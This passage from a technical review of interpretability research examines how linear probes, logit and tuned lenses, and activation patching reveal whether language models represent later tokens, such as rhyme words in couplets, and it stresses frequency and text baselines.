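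Skipping the successor baseline is riskiest in the early layers, where a next-token probe can score well by using the current word to predict what usually follows it. In deeper layers, the current word becomes harder for a linear probe to use, while the lenses begin to recover the model's final prediction. Probe accuracy could stay flat across layers even as its source shifts from successor statistics to the model's computation. Plotting the probe's margin over the successor baseline at each layer would separate the two.

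### Which results had a frequency baseline

The studies put the main changes at different depths, and they compared their scores with different things.

| Study | Largest model | Decoder | Depth of the main change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 8B | Tuned lens | About 16% for determiners, 60% for content words | Token frequencies, for the mix of guesses only |
| Lad and colleagues | 6.9B | Logit lens | From about 50% | None for the lens, balanced classes for "-ing" |
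| Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal | 8B | Logit lens | 56–80% | Chance rate of 25% |
| Curth and colleagues | 14B | Logit lens | From about 67% | Stories of other lengths |
| Li and Subramani | 8B | Linear and nonlinear probes | Current word most readable in the first layers | Control task |

Only Gupta and colleagues compared early guesses with token frequencies, and they did so to describe the guesses, not to set a baseline for the match rates. Kongmanee's GPT-2 study had no frequency baseline either. Without such baselines, the curves can't show at which layer the activations first predict better than a guess from frequency or from the current token, though they can still show that readouts change with depth, because a baseline would be the same at every layer.

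In all three logit-lens studies in the table, the next token becomes readable in the second half of the network. The studies use the same decoder, so their matching results aren't independent confirmation that the information is absent from earlier layers.

None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion or fewer. The patterns vary even within that range. Curth and colleagues found that easier stories became readable at earlier layers only in their larger models, and Gupta and colleagues' transition measure worked for three models but failed on the newest one. Applying a percentage of depth from these models to a much larger one would be a guess. Layer numbers transfer even less well, because layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model but less than halfway through a 48-layer one.

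## Probing for later tokens and testing whether the model uses them

A linear probe can also be trained to predict tokens beyond the next one. It is fitted as before to activations from position t, but the label is the token at position t+k, so k = 1 is the next token. Success at the last layer is guaranteed only for k = 1.

Frequency baselines matter more as k, the number of steps ahead, grows. Common tokens are about as common eight steps ahead as one step ahead, so the unigram baseline hardly changes while the probe's score falls towards it. If the five most common tokens cover 25% of the labels, the baseline's top-5 accuracy is 25%. A probe with 70% at k = 1 beats it by 45 points, but one with 28% at k = 8 beats it by only 3. Without the baseline, the 28% might be read as strong evidence that the model predicts tokens eight steps ahead.

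A probe can also score well because the text is predictable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that always outputs the same token and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of either model's future tokens, though neither task requires planning.

### Future Lens

In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues tried to decode up to four tokens from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model. They trained linear decoders on 100,000 positions from The Pile and tested them on 1,000. One type of decoder predicts a later activation instead of predicting vocabulary scores directly, and it works much like a tuned lens for a later token.

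They also used prompts as decoders, copying the activation into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and letting the model continue. A learned version replaced the handwritten prompt with ten trained vectors. The table gives each decoder's accuracy at its best layer.

| Decoder | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, to the vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
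| Linear, to the later activation | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Handwritten prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

A baseline that used counts of token pairs from 900,000 documents scored 20.1% at k = 2. The linear decoders scored 7 to 9 points higher than this baseline and the learned prompt scored 28 points higher, while the handwritten prompts matched it. The researchers didn't compute a baseline for k = 3 or 4, so we can't tell whether the linear decoders would still beat one there.

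The handwritten prompts work better at greater distances because the model also receives more of its original output. For the token at k = 4, it receives the three tokens it originally generated before that one. The fairest baseline would use the same prompt and three tokens but leave out the copied activation.

The test positions were also easier than average, because the researchers kept only those where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. At k = 2, predictions made with the learned prompt were correct 26% of the time when the model's confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when it was above 90%.

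This kind of look-ahead doesn't have to come from planning. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that linear maps predicting later tokens from Gemma 2's activations relied more on features that help predict the next token than on features the model had learned for the sake of later ones. The paper attributes this to tokens at different positions requiring similar features. For example, a feature that marks a passage as legal text would help predict every token in it.

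### Properties of the whole answer

A probe's target can also be a property of the entire response. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, recorded activations at the end of the prompt and trained probes for six such properties:

- the length of the response
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal the model introduces into a story
- which option it chooses after explaining its reasoning
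- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether its verdict on a statement is correct

The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers, so the results don't show what a linear map could recover.

The researchers balanced the classes and compared the classification probes with random guessing. They excluded stories that named the animal in the first two words, and responses that opened with the chosen option. They also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. The classification probes beat random guessing in both settings. Probes also predicted response length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

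None of these controls uses the words of the prompt. In the animal task, the prompt includes the story's first sentence, and a frog is probably more likely in a story that opens beside a pond. A classifier trained on the prompt's word counts could learn this association, which might well hold in another set of stories.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) compares a linear probe with a simple prompt baseline. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 when predicting whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass, while a predictor that used only the prompt's length reached 0.657. A classifier that used the prompt's words might narrow the gap, because length is a crude summary of a prompt.

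*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can change how far ahead probes appear to predict. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 500 stories each. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters, in the story's world, or some combination of these. Linear probes then predicted the labels of later events from the activation at the end of one event.

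The researchers scored the probes by average precision, where a constant guess scores roughly the label's frequency. They also trained text-only predictors on a separate model's embeddings of the story so far. The table gives the probes' gains for the next event.

| Model | Gain over label frequency | Gain over the better text predictor |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen | 0.213 | 0.041 |
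| Gemma | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral | 0.190 | 0.081 |

In every model, the probes significantly beat the label-frequency baseline up to at least four events ahead. They significantly beat both text predictors only for the next event, so most of their apparent ability to predict later events could come from information already in the story's text. With only 100 test stories per model, a small advantage for later events might have gone undetected, but a stronger text predictor might also have erased the advantage for the next event.

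### The rhyme at the end of the next line

Ma and Rui's study covers both ordinary text and a task in which a later token has to meet a known constraint. On text from The Pile, the probes' top-5 accuracy fell steadily as k grew, reaching the level of the unigram baseline at k = 8.

The result at k = 8 may partly reflect a lack of data, since Ma and Rui trained full-vocabulary probes on only about 105,000 positions. Czinczoll and colleagues used up to 1.6 million training positions to probe up to 20 tokens ahead in smaller models. One model trained to predict several tokens at once had the highest probe accuracy for k from 2 to 5, but had lower accuracy than the ordinary next-token model from k = 12. This difference suggests that at least one probe found some signal that far ahead. However, the study split its data by position rather than by document, so the probes may have benefited from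 recognising documents.

For the constrained task, Ma and Rui used rhyming couplets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, 1,000 for training and 200 for validation. The researchers removed most of each second line and had the model under study complete it by greedy decoding. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The label is the model's own rhyming word, here "night", which came eight tokens after the line break on average.

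Probes at the line break predicted this word far better than the k = 8 probes predicted tokens in ordinary text, though the comparison isn't quite fair because rhyming words and ordinary tokens have different frequencies. It is better to compare the line break with the first token of the second line, since the probes at both positions have the same labels and therefore the same unigram baseline. The probe at the first token did worse, even though that token is one step closer to the rhyme.

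The researchers measured this gap at every layer and reported the largest one for each model. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the intervals included zero for models with up to 8 billion parameters, but the largest model had a clear gap.

Taking the largest gap across layers biases the result upward. With 200 couplets, the standard error of a gap could be about 0.05 if the two probes' errors were unrelated, so chance might account for a good deal of Gemma's 0.11 gap. The 0.38 gap is much too large for chance to explain a good deal of it.

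The gap controls for label frequency but not for the prompt. A table of common rhymes for the first line's last word could also predict "night" from "fright". Ma and Rui acknowledge that the line break may similarly attend to the rhyme word and passively store information that later computation never uses. They also note that their pronunciation dictionary misses some valid rhymes and that couplets written by Claude may have biases that inflate the probes' accuracy.

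### Swapping one activation

To find out whether the models use what the probes read, Ma and Rui turned to activation patching:

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear".
2. Run the "fear" prompt and store the activation at one layer and position.
3. Run the "fright" prompt, put the stored activation in the same place, and let the model finish the second line.
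4. Repeat this with random sampling and count how often the line rhymes with "fear".
5. Compare that rate with the rate after inserting a vector of zeros or an activation from an unrelated sentence.

One patched run ended "and hoped that someone would appear". The researchers sampled 20 completions for each of five pairs of prompts, giving 100 completions per layer and position. They tested the zero vector and the unrelated sentence at the first line's last word in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, and both produced almost none of the new rhymes. This rules out that just any disturbance at that position would produce them.

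At the line break in Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer produced the new rhyme at a peak rate of 0.63 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78), at layer 33 of 62. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, although the probes had succeeded there.

The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when the researchers replaced the activations at all layers of one position at once.

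| Model | First line's last word | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in early layers but became much less effective around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Attention probably copies the rhyme information to the line break at about that depth, and the model then uses it from there to write the second line. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) in layers 28 and 30. When they changed the last word's activation but let the change act only through those five heads, the new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, about nine tenths of the 63% peak. Using randomly chosen heads instead had no effect.

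Steering is a related test that adds a vector to the activation instead of replacing it. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) computed the average difference between activations for two families of rhymes and added it at one position. Steering at the first line's last word consistently changed the rhyme across 23 models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui's steering experiments also agreed with their patching results.

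### Reading, using and planning

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the line break, but replacing everything at that position barely changes the rhyme. The models instead take the rhyme information from the first line's last word. So a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information at the position the probe reads.

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the result doesn't show that the model has chosen a word by the line break, because the activation may hold only the sound that the line has to end with. The probe's label was a particular word, such as "night", but Ma and Rui counted any word that rhymed with the other prompt.

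Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a specific later token or concept and also shape the preceding words so that the token or concept fits. In Qwen-3 models, they suppressed features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened features for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

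Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion than Hanna and Ameisen. They removed the first line and the final word of the second line, then had the model fill in that word. When the second line had been written under steering, the model filled in the new rhyme nearly as often as it filled in the original rhyme for ordinary lines. The disagreement may come partly from the methods, since Hanna and Ameisen's search missed some rhyme features.

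The evidence is clearer when the later token is only two steps away. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next token should be "an" because the likely noun is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found features for the noun that were already active before the article. Setting them to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had got the article wrong. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* reports that late-layer activations at this position also predict the coming noun when decoded with a version of the Future Lens map. A next-token probe that correctly predicts "an" may therefore be relying on information about "accountant".

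### What a swap can miss

Swapping the full activation at a position between two prompts tests everything stored there, but a probe reads only certain directions. If the swap has no effect, the probe's directions probably have little influence on their own at that position. If it has an effect, something else in the activation may be responsible. In late layers, a full swap at the last position is nearly useless for testing a next-token probe. At the final layer, the prediction depends only on the swapped activation, so the model must output the other prompt's next token.

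A narrower test changes only what the probe reads. For a choice between "is" and "are", let w be the probe's row for "are" minus its row for "is". If h is the original activation and g is the one from the other prompt, the patched activation is

h + ((w·g − w·h) / (w·w)) × w

The probe now gives the same score difference as it would for g, and the component of h perpendicular to w is unchanged. For example, if w = (1, 0), h = (3, 4) and g = (−1, 2), the result is (−1, 4). Causal basis extraction, described earlier, similarly tests individual directions.

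A probe can score well without providing a direction that controls the model's output. Jung and colleagues steered stories along a direction taken from their probe for changes between characters. In OLMo, at the second-highest strength, steering one way raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by 24. Gemma's probes had the highest scores of the four models, but steering it either way at high strengths lowered the share, and many of the stories degenerated.

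Interventions can also create activations that the model would never produce on its own. After a patch at the line break, the first line still ends in "fright" while the next position holds information from "fear". Ma and Rui acknowledge that the model might respond to the inserted activation even if it doesn't normally rely on that position. Steering can push activations further from normal. At the highest steering strength in OLMo, 7 of 100 stories contained no recognisable events.

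When a patch has no effect, the model may be able to get the same information another way. In Qwen3-32B, later tokens can attend directly to "fright", so a copy at the line break could be a backup that the model rarely uses. Blocking attention from the second line to that word, while leaving the line break intact, would test this.

The same problem affects a follow-up to the animal probes. Hanna and Ameisen retrained the probe on Llama-3-8B and got F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. F1 combines precision and recall, and a constant guess can't score above 0.25 when F1 is averaged over four animals. They then replaced the activations at the last prompt token, at all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. This is good evidence that the last token's activation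 doesn't determine the animal by itself, but the model could still use information from the story's first sentence at the earlier positions.

The experiment also used only five pairs of prompts, and at the best layer in Gemma-3-27B, the rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Ma and Rui account for this variation by resampling whole pairs to compute their interval, but five pairs allow only 126 distinct samples, so the interval is rough. Choosing the best of 62 layers may also have raised the 0.63 rate slightly. Patching all layers at once avoids that choice and gave 67%, and the contrast with the other models is far too large for the choice of layer to explain.

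Patching one place at a time can also miss information that is spread over several places. In Gemma-3-27B, patching any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none, but patching five together produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. Similarly, a token position that seems unimportant by itself might still matter in combination with others.
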